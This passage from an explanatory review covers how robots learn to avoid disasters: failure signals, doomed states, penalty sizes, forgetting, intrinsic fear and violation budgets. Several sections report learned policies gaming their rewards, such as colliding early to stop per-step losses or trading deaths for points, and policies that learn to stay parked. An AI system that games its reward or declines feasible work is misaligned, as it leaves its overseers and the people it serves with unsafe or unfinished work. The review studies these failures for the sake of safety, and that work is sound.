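*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such failures to find out which recoveries the robot should practise. A language model that writes and runs code first rebuilds the workstation in a physics simulator from recordings of the real robot, adjusting the objects' positions and contact properties until a replayed movement matches the real camera images. It then attempts the task in this copy, diagnoses any failures and develops corrections. Successful attempts train a task policy, and successful corrections train a separate recovery policy that follows instructions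 such as "push the stuck ring down". For four real tasks, the system developed 25 recovery skills in simulation, where the failures could not damage anything.

On the real robot, a vision-language model compares recent camera images with the starting scene. If something is out of place and the recovery policy has learned a suitable correction, the policy has up to 50 seconds to make it. If it fails or has no suitable skill, a human operator demonstrates the recovery, and Recova adds the recording to its training data. Recova does not train on the failed stretches. It uses failures mainly to identify which recovery is missing, whereas RECAP uses them to teach the policy what bad actions look like.

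The starting policy succeeded in 19 of 80 real trials, 20 for each of four tasks. Further training on its own successes and on human demonstrations raised that to 62, and switching on recovery skills raised it to 70. Most of the improvement therefore came from better task training. Recovery skills helped most with stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced object can block every later step.

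The system also needed less help over time. While the robot was learning to draw a mahjong tile, a person had to take over in seven of the eight attempts in the first round and none of the seven in the fourth. Seven attempts are too few to conclude that the robot no longer needed help. If it still needed help in a third of its attempts, it would have about a 6% chance of completing seven in a row without any. In a later session with four robots working at once, people controlled the robots for 11% of the total robot time.

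Learning from failure may also have an advantage over relying on a safety filter, which can correct the same bad action repeatedly without changing the policy that produces it. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested an alternative in simulation. They recorded the corrections a filter would have made, without applying them, and trained the policy on the useful ones. With their main model, average success across ten tasks rose from 66.0% to 74.5%, and a score for unwanted contact caused by the policy fell by 35.6%. An active filter reduced contact slightly more but cut success to 49.1%, because it kept steering the gripper away from targets close to protected objects. The alternative requires letting the robot make unwanted contact while the data is recorded, which is acceptable in simulation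 but could be dangerous on hardware.

### Failed demonstrations and damaged robots

Researchers looked for ways to learn from failure well before these systems. *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) is about teaching a robot something that the teacher can't do. The robot received two failed human attempts, then tried movements close to them without copying either exactly. It explored more widely where the two attempts differed more.

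The robot learned to flip a foam block onto its end after an average of 4.2 attempts, and to launch a ball into a basket after 6.7. Both tasks involved only one joint. In simulated problems with more variables, searching near the person's last attempt usually worked better than the methods that avoided known failures, because knowing what went wrong is less useful when there are many other ways to fail. Grollman and Billard also said their proposal applied only to failures that are not catastrophic.

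*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes how a robot that has lost a leg or the full use of a motor can learn to keep going without anyone carrying it back to the start. Before the mission, a simulation of the intact robot generates hundreds of possible movements. After the damage, the robot tries one, measures where it ends up and corrects its predictions for the others. A planner then picks the next movement using those predictions, their uncertainty and a map of the obstacles.

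In a simulated test with a two-wheeled robot whose right wheel ran at half speed, the planner with learning took about 22 movements to reach each target, compared with 32 without learning. The team also reports that a real six-legged robot recovered most of its ability to walk. The planner's penalty for a predicted collision was ten times its reward for reaching the target, so the robot learned by trial and error while trying to avoid further damage. This was possible because the robot had an accurate map and a motion-capture system that tracked its position.

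### Could a robot learn from disasters this way?

All of these real-robot experiments limited the possible damage and had a way to tell when the robot had failed, and the robot or a person could then set up another attempt. The table shows how each team did this.

| System | Typical failure | How the failure became known | What kept it affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone trained on crashes | Hitting a wall or a chair | Accelerometer | Cheap replaceable hull, and the drone could usually fly back to the start |
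| RECAP | A bad fold, spilled coffee or running out of time | Human labels | Arms in a fixed position, with people to reset the scene and sometimes take over |
| Recova | A stuck ring or a fallen tile | Automatic checks of camera images | Early practice in simulation, small objects and an operator on hand |
| Failed demonstrations | A toppled foam block or a missed basket | The result was visible | Light objects and simple movements |
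| Reset-free Trial-and-Error | Moving the wrong way after losing a leg | Motion capture | A known map and a planner that avoided obstacles |

None of these studies shows that a robot can learn to avoid disasters by experiencing them. The crashes that Gandhi and colleagues describe were not disasters in the sense used here. They use the term "catastrophic failure", but say its cost was negligible because the hulls were cheap and easy to replace. If the same drone had flown into someone's eye, the team could not have just recorded the crash and started another trial.

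The number of attempts is also a problem. The drone needed thousands of collisions, and the shirt-folding robot needed 1,200 attempts to correct one habit and still failed 3% of the time. A 3% failure rate is good for laundry, but keeping the chance of disaster to 1% over 5,000 trials would require a rate of about two disasters per million trials, as calculated earlier, which is roughly 15,000 times lower.

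Learning from minor failures may still help prevent some disasters. An arm that has practised backing out of jams is less likely to press on a stuck plug until its wrist breaks. Images that a hobby drone collects near walls might also help a heavier drone with exposed rotors. Both ideas are plausible, but none of these experiments tested them. They also apply only to disasters that begin with a minor failure or look like one.

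The arrangements that made these failures tolerable may not work for faster or more serious ones. Recova's monitor checks for trouble every ten seconds and typically takes another 4.5 seconds to return a result, while the robot keeps moving. That delay is acceptable when a ring is stuck, but the robot could injure a person whose hand is in the way before the monitor responds.

Human help can also keep the robot from learning what is dangerous. RECAP can train on a whole attempt even if an operator took over partway through, and the label records only whether the attempt succeeded in the end. Suppose the arm moves towards a bystander, the operator steers it away, and the robot then finishes making the coffee. The attempt counts as a success, so the value function may learn to rate the moment before the rescue as promising. If the operator always intervenes in time, the data contains no example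 of the arm hitting someone. If the arm did hit someone, that attempt would get the same failure label as one that ended with a badly folded shirt.

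## Defining the disaster and the states that lead to it

Before a robot can learn to avoid a disaster, someone has to turn an instruction such as "never run into a person" into a test that software can apply at every step.

### Three ways to write the rule

The *failure set* contains all states that break the rule. For a delivery cart, these are the states in which the cart is touching a person. The *violation signal* is 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it. The *signed safety margin* is positive outside the set and negative inside it, and it usually shrinks as the robot approaches the boundary.

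Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. Their margin was

margin = (distance from the obstacle's centre)² − 0.5².

At 0.9 m from the centre the margin is +0.56, at 0.6 m it is +0.11, and at 0.4 m, inside the obstacle, it is −0.09. The violation signal is 0 at both 0.9 m and 0.6 m, so it doesn't show that 0.6 m is more dangerous. The margin shrinks as the car nears the obstacle, so a learner can use it to identify the direction of danger before the car hits anything.

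A violation signal also doesn't show how bad a violation was. In a test with a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, the same team counted a violation if at least one sweet fell out. Some runs spilled one sweet and others spilled about 85% of the bag, but the signal was 1 in both cases. A margin doesn't automatically fix this, because the distance past a boundary may have little to do with the amount of harm.

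*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared the two kinds of signal in simulation, training robots with either a two-valued signal, +1 when safe and −5 on collision, or a continuous margin. With the margin, a wheeled robot reached its goal without a violation in 54% of episodes, compared with 31% for the two-valued signal. For a robot arm, the figures were 45% and 25%. Tayal and Nambi think the two-valued signal made the robots back off too early because it carried no information away from the point of collision. But it also led to a lower total safety cost in both tests, and to a higher success rate in a household fetching task, 60% against 49%. The margin reduced needless caution more than it reduced violations, perhaps partly because it was itself estimated from images.

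Teams that have only yes-or-no labels often train a classifier and use its output as the margin. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) point out that such a classifier doesn't show how close a state is to failure. For example, the training formula that Nakamura's team used penalises a safe image only if it scores below a fixed positive number. Above that number, nothing pushes the score higher, so the output can have the right sign even though its size means very little.

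### Doomed before anything has happened

Consider a cart that can brake but not steer. It is moving at 2 m/s, can slow down by 4 m/s every second, and takes 0.1 seconds to start braking. It needs

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m.

Without the delay, the cart would need 0.5 m to stop. If it is 0.4 m from a person who is standing still, it has touched no one but can't avoid a collision, so it is in a doomed state. It would hit the person at about 0.9 m/s with instant braking and about 1.5 m/s with the delay.

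In the table, the margin is the distance to the person, and the delay applies throughout.

| Distance to the person | Violation signal | Margin now | Lowest margin with the hardest braking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0 | +1.0 m | +0.3 m | Safe |
| 0.4 m | 0 | +0.4 m | −0.3 m | Doomed |
| In contact | 1 | 0 or less | −0.7 m or less | Violation |

A value of −0.3 m means that the cart would come to rest 0.3 m too far on if the person were not in the way. This fourth column is the *safety value*, which Nakamura and colleagues take from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It is the lowest margin the robot will reach from now on if it does its best to stay safe:

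safety value = the smaller of (margin now) and (safety value after the best available action).

A state is doomed if it has a negative safety value but no violation has happened yet.

If the cart keeps its speed, it covers the last 0.7 m in 0.35 seconds. Nakamura's team recorded their robot arm at 15 images a second. At that rate, about five images would show the cart when it can no longer avoid the person. Labelling only the collision as a failure marks all five as safe, so a detector that reproduces those labels raises the alarm too late. The trainer has to label these doomed states as well, or calculate them from the failure set and a model of how the robot moves.

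The team demonstrated the difference on a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but a violation occurred if either fell over. In one sequence, the failure classifier detected a violation only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the safety value turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. In this single example, the point of no return came 14 steps before the visible failure.

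Another way to label doomed states is to test whether the robot could still have avoided disaster. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, follow each proposed action with a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as braking. They count the action as a hazard if the robot hits something during the action or the backup. If a push makes a collision unavoidable, the push itself is therefore labelled a hazard. The method can be too strict because it tests only one backup manoeuvre. If the cart could steer, it might have room to swerve at 0.4 m, but a braking test would still label it doomed.

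Whether a state is doomed depends on what the robot can do, and a learned model may get that wrong. When Nakamura's team trained a model of the car on data that contained no right turns, the model marked states as doomed when a right turn was the only way to avoid disaster.

The physics of the objects also matters. The same team trained a safety filter on a red Skittles bag, and it also prevented spills from green and purple ones. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. A spill means the same thing for both brands, but different movements make it unavoidable. The team suspect that the model recognised the bags as similar but could not predict how the stiffer ones would move.

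### Where the labels come from

The simplest labels come from limits on measured quantities such as force, position or temperature. Software can check these limits at every step without anyone reviewing the data. But they cover only what the sensors measure. A force limit at the wrist may catch a jammed plug but miss the robot's elbow pinning someone's arm to the table. Contact force also appears only after contact, which is too late for the cart.

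People can label failures that are hard to express as a limit. No simple formula describes sweets falling out of a soft bag, so Nakamura's team marked visible spills by hand in 1,300 recordings. Labelling takes time, and annotators can mark only what the images show, where a spill is easier to see than the sharp tug that made it inevitable.

An image classifier trained on such labels can label new images, but it can't recover information the camera never recorded. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72 °C, and a thermal camera supplied the labels automatically. A safety filter that used both thermal and colour images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one that used only colour images failed to lift it in time in 85% of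 trials.

A classifier using the colour images labelled 87% of them correctly, but most of the images were safe, so this figure overstates how well it could tell safe images from unsafe ones. When Kim and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their second task was pouring from an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A spill was easy to recognise once the rice was on the plate, but the images did not show whether the bottle was full. Using colour images alone, the model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. When it also used a touch sensor on the gripper, it made that mistake only once. Better image labels would not have helped, because the missing information was the bottle's weight.

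A vision-language model can replace the human annotator. Tayal and Nambi had one score each image from 0 to 1 on five questions, which they weighted by importance:

- how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5)
- whether the robot is moving towards an obstacle (4)
- whether it is touching one (5)
- how much of the obstacle is hidden from view (2)
- how little room there is to manoeuvre (3)

If an image scores 0.8, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.6, its total is 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 1.8 = 10.8 out of a possible 19. A formula fitted to past episodes converts the total into a signed margin, which ShieldVLA uses to train its safety critic. The fitting only requires knowing whether anything unsafe happened in each episode, so every image in an unsafe episode is labeled unsafe, including those from its harmless opening seconds.

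The scores were weakest on images from just before contact, where they mattered most. On those images, the best version ranked a dangerous image above a safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without that version's two extra questions, the figure was 51%. A smaller scoring model gave the same answer to every question about an image, so asking several added no information. All of these tests were in simulation.

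AnySafe lets a user define the disaster at run time with an example image, whereas the methods so far fix the definition before the robot starts work. In the hardware test, a robot arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush, and the user supplied a picture of chocolates in a place where they were not allowed. The software compared the current scene with that picture and used how much they differed as the margin. When the picture showed a region between two that the existing fixed filters had learned to protect, AnySafe detected the new danger and those filters did not.

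The user also has to decide how closely a state must resemble the picture of a failure to count as that failure. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate this threshold with pairs of images labelled as showing the same failure or not. In simulation, they labelled two car positions as the same failure if the positions were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of each other. With these three settings and a small extra buffer, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. The statistical guarantee covers the recognition of failures similar to the picture, but not the doomed states that lead to them.

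AnySafe still needs a lot of labelled data. The model's raw image representation did not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones well, so the team trained an additional network on the positions of the objects. Without that network, accuracy in the car test fell from 94% to 76%, with safe and unsafe states weighted equally. The method also works only with images of the kind the model saw in training. These are easy to produce for a failure such as misplaced chocolates, but nobody should stage them for an injury such as a crushed hand.

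### Too narrow or too wide

A definition is too narrow if harm can occur without breaking it. The rule for the red blocks suits solid blocks, which can tilt without damage. It would be too narrow for wine glasses, because a glass can crack without falling over. A collision rule for the cart is too narrow in time, since it leaves out the last 0.7 m before impact.

A wider forbidden zone would solve this problem, but a limit that depends on the cart's speed would rule out far fewer harmless states. If the person walks towards the cart at 1 m/s, they cover 0.6 m in the 0.6 seconds the cart takes to react and stop. Added to the 0.7 m the cart itself travels, that makes 1.3 m. A rule that the cart must never come within 1.3 m of anyone would cover this case, but the cart could then hardly use a busy corridor. When the cart is moving at 0.5 m/s, it needs only about 0.3 m, even with the person approaching.

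A stricter threshold can have the same effect as a wider definition. In the block-lifting task, Nakamura's team tried an existing method that estimates the risk of each action and overrides any action above a set level. When they lowered that level from 10% to 5%, the share of runs in which a block fell dropped from 28% to 22%, but the share in which no block fell and the robot didn't finish the task rose from 4% to 70%. With their own filter, which used the safety value, a block fell in 20% of runs and the robot finished the task in all the others. With 50 runs per setting, the rise in unfinished runs is clear, but the small differences in how often a block fell are uncertain.

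A good definition can also become too broad in practice if the robot's image processing loses the detail that separates safe from unsafe. Suppose a filter sorts similar situations into groups and makes one decision for each group. If 30 out of 100 safe actions share a group with a hazard, the filter must refuse those 30 to refuse every hazard. Mootz and colleagues call this share the *overlap* and prove that no filter of this kind can do better on the recorded data. Of the three designs they compared in a visual navigation task, the one with a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions, and let the robot reach the most goals.

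### Harm that nobody listed

In early 2026, footage circulated of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot weighing about 32 kg, losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. According to the technology news site Futurism, a man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. The robot thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground and bloodied his nose.

Eren Chen, who shared the footage, claimed that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, a competitor, and the video doesn't show how Unitree trained the policy. Futurism reports that G1 robots in other videos often thrash the same way when they fall.

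If Chen is right, the training rewarded getting up and did too little to discourage hitting anyone while doing so. A standard list of robot failures would probably include the fall, but might not include the movements after the fall began, which caused the injury. Penalties designed to protect the robot could also fail to discourage such a blow. The Disney team's fall training, for example, penalised impacts on the robot's head, shoulders and elbows, but a blow that breaks a person's nose may put little force on a metal foot.

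Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, describes a second incident, in which a G1 in a clown wig kicked a child in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang in June. The child was not seriously hurt. This robot had not fallen, and the kick looked like a normal part of its routine. The same movement in an empty room would have been harmless, so a rule about the robot's posture or balance would have missed this case as well.

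A rule limiting how fast any limb may move while a person is within reach might cover both incidents. The robot would need to detect where people are, which is difficult if it is lying on its side with its cameras facing the floor.

Automatic methods offer only limited help in finding such gaps. Tayal and Nambi took pairs of images that the scoring had ranked in the wrong order and showed them to a larger model, which proposed new questions, such as whether an obstacle overlapped the robot's view. But each pair consisted of one image already labelled unsafe and one labelled safe, so the process refines the description of known harms. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their filter, which can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict. Designers have to think of any harm that is missing from both the labels and the data, or find out about it after someone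 gets hurt.

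## Why a large penalty for disasters is not enough

Once software can recognise a disaster, the simplest way to use that signal is to subtract points whenever one happens. The learning loop stays the same, and the designer only has to choose the size of the penalty. However, a good size is hard to choose, and even a well-chosen penalty may stop working.

### A shortcut with a 1% risk

Suppose a delivery cart can take a shortcut that saves time and earns it 10 extra points, but on 1% of passes it hits someone. Compared with a safe route, the shortcut changes the cart's average score by

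10 − 0.01 × penalty.

Suppose a shortcut gains a robot 10 points per pass but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the penalty for a disaster is 100 points, taking the shortcut still gains an average of 9 points per pass. The robot scores higher by avoiding the shortcut only if the penalty exceeds 1,000 points.

The required penalty is larger when the collision comes later. If the robot gets the points at once and collides 50 steps later, a discount of 0.97 per step shrinks the penalty to 22% of its full size when the robot chooses, so the penalty would have to exceed about 4,600. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates the required penalty for cases where an unsafe action makes disaster certain within a known number of steps. The penalty has to outweigh the best rewards the robot could collect before the disaster.

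Even a large enough penalty has no effect until the first collision, which comes after 100 passes on average. Until then, the cart gets only the benefit of the shortcut, and training strengthens its habit of taking it. The cart has a 37% chance of completing its first 100 passes without a collision.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, make the same calculation for a car learning to overtake. If all other outcomes score between −1 and 1, the penalty for an accident must be much larger than 1/*p* to keep the chance of one down to *p*. They want *p* to be about one in a billion, so the penalty would have to be far more than a billion.

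Penalties that large make the scores very noisy. With a penalty of 2,000, the cart's shortcut loses 10 points per pass on average, but each pass scores either +10 or −1,990. Estimating the average with a typical error of 5 points would take about 1,600 passes and 16 collisions. If the risk were one in a million and the penalty 20 million, the same estimate would take about 16 million passes and still about 16 collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the rules against collisions belong outside the learned part of the system. In their design, the learned policy chooses the manoeuvre, and a conventional planner with fixed constraints carries it out.

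### When stopping scores best

Raising the penalty further can teach the robot to do nothing. Suppose the cart earns 50 points for a delivery by the safe route, but while it is still learning to steer, 5% of its attempts end in a collision. With a penalty of 2,000, an attempt is worth

0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −52.5.

Staying parked is worth 0. With practice, the cart's collision rate might fall to 0.1%, which would make an attempt worth about +48. But a cart that has learned to stay parked never gets that practice.

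According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), failure penalties and safety constraints often produce overly cautious policies that explore too little. Penalties for movement can similarly encourage inaction. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot earned its main reward at the end of each attempt and received small penalties throughout, which were larger when it walked. Because later penalties counted for less, it learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target. The researchers had to add a small penalty for standing far from the target.

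If the penalty for a disaster is too small, a robot can learn to cause the disaster. For example, if it loses a point at every step and a collision ends the attempt, it can limit its losses by colliding early. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a similar result with a simulated robot arm moving among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the attempt, the policy's collision rate went to 100% unless the reward also included a penalty for coming close to a pillar. A plausible reason is that the reward subtracted points at every step for elapsed time and distance from the goal, and a collision stopped those losses.

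Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible:

penalty = (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) × *D* ÷ *C*.

*D* is the largest expected number of steps an attempt can take to end. *C* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. For the cart, if each route counts as one step, the rewards differ by 10, *D* is 1 and *C* is 0.01, which again gives 1,000. *D* and *C* are usually unknown, so the team's algorithm estimates the penalty from the robot's value estimates. When outcomes are partly random, the algorithm raises the penalty gradually as the robot keeps ending up in unsafe states, so it doesn't help when even one visit is unacceptable.

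In theory, penalties work better than these examples suggest. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that for a robot whose movements are fully predictable, some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. Any larger penalty does the same, so the parked cart is a failure of learning rather than of the objective. They warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration and numerical problems in practice, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods beat algorithms designed to respect safety limits.

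Penalties can work well for common, minor collisions. In *The One RING* (2024), a paper on indoor robot navigation, a penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of runs without a collision from 47% to 61%. Before the change, more than half of the runs included a collision, so the policy had plenty of examples to learn from. A robot that successfully avoids disasters has very few examples from which to learn the penalty for them.

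### How a network forgets a disaster

Many off-policy methods train on a store of past attempts and discard the oldest when it is full. Suppose the store holds 10,000 attempts and one in ten of the early ones ends in disaster. The network then has 1,000 examples of disaster to learn from, enough for the penalty to work. When the disaster rate falls to one in 10,000, the store holds about one example. If each training update uses 64 attempts drawn at random, that example appears in only about one update in 156, and it eventually drops out of the store.

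After that, nothing keeps the value estimates for the dangerous states low. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on safe trips also shifts its estimates for places the robot no longer visits. A lookup table with a separate entry for each state would avoid this problem, but it would be impossibly large for a robot with cameras. Lipton and colleagues argue that keeping every attempt forever doesn't solve the problem, because disasters become a vanishing share of the data.

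The simplest demonstration by Lipton's group, from 2016, is a toy game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope and can step left or right. Higher positions earn more reward, but stepping past the top edge means falling off, a catastrophe. The correct policy is to climb, then turn back near the edge. A standard learner, the deep Q-network (DQN), quickly found a good policy. With further training, it drifted into always moving right, fell off, relearned to avoid the edge, and later drifted again. Because the reward rises all the way to the edge, a network without recent examples of falling is likely to rate the next step up as better still. Lipton's group compare this with a robot barber that is praised for ever closer shaves.

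In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used the video game Pong to test whether forgetting was why learners kept causing disasters despite a large penalty. They counted moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. They set the penalty higher than the best score the learner could achieve, so that causing a catastrophe was never worth it, but the learner never stopped causing them.

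There were two possible explanations. The policy might have been picking bad actions by chance, since it chose partly at random, or continued training might have been erasing what it had learned. To test these, the team switched the randomness and the learning on and off separately. An overseer blocked each catastrophic action in these runs, so the table counts attempted catastrophic actions.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
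|---|---|---|
| Partly random | On | 0.012 |
| Always the likeliest action | On | 0.079 |
| Partly random | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the likeliest action | Off | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued made things worse. Attempts at catastrophic actions fell only when the team switched learning off. Even after the learner had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

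Freezing the policy is a partial remedy, since a robot with a frozen policy can't adapt to a worn wheel or a rearranged corridor. The timing also matters, because a policy frozen when the probability was 0.3 would have kept that risk.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, records disasters in a separate store. The algorithm keeps the ordinary learner and its store, and adds three steps.

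1. When a catastrophe happens, the software copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is the *fear radius*. Earlier states from the same attempt go into a safe buffer.
2. After every move, it trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer. However rare catastrophes become, half of the fear model's training examples still come from just before one.
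3. The software multiplies the fear model's danger estimate for the next state by a *fear factor* and subtracts the result from the target that the Q-values learn to match:

target = reward + value of the best next action − fear factor × estimated danger.

In Adventure Seeker, the reward is at most 1 per move and the fear factor is 40. If the fear model gives a state near the edge a danger of 0.5, the training target drops by 20, far more than the reward for climbing. The penalty applies several steps before the fall, and it continues to apply long after the last fall has been dropped from the ordinary replay buffer.

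The fear radius has to be long enough for the robot to correct its course. Five moves were enough on the slope. In Cart-Pole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole, some runs with a short radius kept failing. Their fear models signaled danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. The team widened the radius to 20 moves.

In Adventure Seeker, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept falling periodically. Intrinsic fear also did far better in Cart-Pole. A simpler fix, showing the ordinary DQN its stored catastrophes more often, brought no improvement. Marking the states that lead up to a disaster seems to matter, as well as remembering the disaster itself.

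Results in the three Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the learner scored higher and died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary learner scored nothing in the time allowed, while the new one learned quickly. In Seaquest, scores rose but the death rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the learner was accepting deaths in exchange for points, which is possible because the fear penalty is finite and other rewards can outweigh it.

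There is also a proven limit on how much reward the method can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction *ε* of its time in danger states, then fear lowers the average reward by no more than fear factor × *ε*. With *ε* at 1% and the factor of 0.5 from the Atari games, the loss is at most 0.005. With the factor of 40, it could be as much as 0.4, out of a maximum reward of 1. A cart in a busy corridor may have to spend much more than 1% of its time close to people, which would raise the limit further.

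### Putting a budget on violations

Penalties and fear factors are both prices that somebody has to guess. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer state a limit instead, such as a violation in no more than 0.5% of attempts, and the training process finds the price. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use a common version, in which the policy learns to maximise

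expected reward − multiplier × (expected violations − budget).

The *multiplier* does the work of a penalty, but it changes during training. In its simplest form, the rule after each batch of attempts is

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (measured violation rate − budget),

with zero as the minimum. If violations exceed the budget, the multiplier rises and they become more expensive. If they stay below it, the multiplier falls and the robot can take more risks.

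The designer no longer has to calculate that the shortcut needs a penalty of 1,000, and the multiplier can adjust if the rewards change. For frequent, minor violations, such as brushing against a wall or briefly going too fast, an average limit may be what the designer wants.

A budget that limits only the average risk can still allow disasters. With a budget of 0.5%, the cart can take the shortcut on half of its trips and a perfectly safe route on the rest. Its average risk is then exactly 0.5%, although each pass through the shortcut is as dangerous as before. A budget of 1% would allow the shortcut on every trip. Over 5,000 trips, the two budgets would permit about 25 and 50 collisions, respectively.

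The cart can also exceed its collision budget while the multiplier is still rising. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the step size is 10,000, and the cart makes 100 trips per batch, all by the shortcut. The measured collision rate averages 1%, so the multiplier rises by about 10,000 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 50 per batch. It takes 20 batches to reach 1,000, the point at which the shortcut is no longer worth taking. By then the cart has made 2,000 trips and hit about 20 people, twice as many as the budget allows.

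A larger step size would get there sooner, but it would also make the multiplier more sensitive to chance. The cart would hit nobody in 37% of batches, and the multiplier would then fall even though the shortcut was no safer.

Tightening the budget doesn't remove the difficulty. A limit of two disasters per million trials, the figure calculated earlier, would let the cart use the shortcut only once in 5,000 trips. But a cart that met this limit would collide about once in 500,000 trips, so almost every batch would show a violation rate of zero and provide almost no information for adjusting the multiplier.

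Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried a budget of zero in simulation, on tasks that included a robot arm pushing an upright block without toppling it and a four-legged robot walking without falling. They combined the multiplier with a safety critic that deliberately overestimates risk, and cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Quite a few failures still happened early in training, when the critic was inaccurate. Average failures dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 attempts. The team say that a robot which learns about failure only from a yes-or-no signal during training has to fail a few times. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also set the limit to zero for two constrained methods in a simulated navigation task, and report that earlier methods like these often exceeded their limits.

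### Later evidence from robots

The forgetting experiments are about a decade old, and slopes, poles and Atari games are very different from a machine that can hurt someone. Later work on robots suggests that the problem persists, although none of it tests this as directly as the Pong experiment did.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a simulated four-legged robot with separate stores for safe and unsafe experience, drawing a fixed share of every training batch from each. Much like Lipton's group, they argue that falls become rare as the policy improves, so a safety predictor trained only on recent experience would forget what falls look like. This argument supports the design but does not measure how much robots forget.

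A robot can also lack examples of danger because its training never produced them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic for handling a bag, trained on the actions of a policy that was itself trained only to stay safe. Such a policy may never grasp the bag. The critic then has little basis for predicting what happens when a working robot drags the bag across a table, which is the kind of situation it is needed for.

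*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots whose circumstances change, unlike in Pong, where the learner forgot even though the game stayed the same. Two running robots lose limbs and get them back, and must stay below a speed limit throughout. A robot arm must move from task to task without tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally could not keep to the safety limits while also remembering earlier skills. The limits were averages, like the cart's budget, and the team note that a rule the robot may never break would also require it never to forget safety-critical behaviour.

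The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes a more hopeful result from robot experiments with Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, a method that first trains a policy under varied simulated conditions, then penalises changes to the parts of the network that mattered most. The robots adapted with less forgetting and kept their average safety costs under control in the conditions tested. But in other work the survey covers, reducing forgetting did not reliably preserve safety, and stronger penalties sometimes reduced task success.

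Even a perfect memory of past disasters would not be enough, because the robot itself changes. The survey recommends rechecking old safety labels against the robot's current movement and sensors. A cart that could stop in 0.7 m with new brakes may need 1 m once they wear, and a stored example labelled "safe" at 0.8 m would then wrongly teach it that 0.8 m is enough room to stop.

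## Obtaining negative examples without causing disasters

A robot that has never hurt anyone has no examples of its own to learn from. It has to learn what to avoid from other sources, such as a person, a simulator, another robot's accident or a milder event that resembles the disaster.

### Learning from a limited amount of damage

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study a learner that gets a yes-or-no *damage signal* after each action. In the simplest version, it tries several options at random and drops each one the first time it causes damage. If an option causes damage with probability *p*, it lasts 1/*p* tries on average. Suppose a delivery cart has three unsafe routes, with collision risks of 10%, 2% and 1% per pass. Before it has dropped all three, it will make an average of

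10 + 50 + 100 = 160 passes

along them. Castellano and colleagues call this number the *exposure*. Its expected value stays finite however long the cart keeps driving, and the cart never drops a perfectly safe route.

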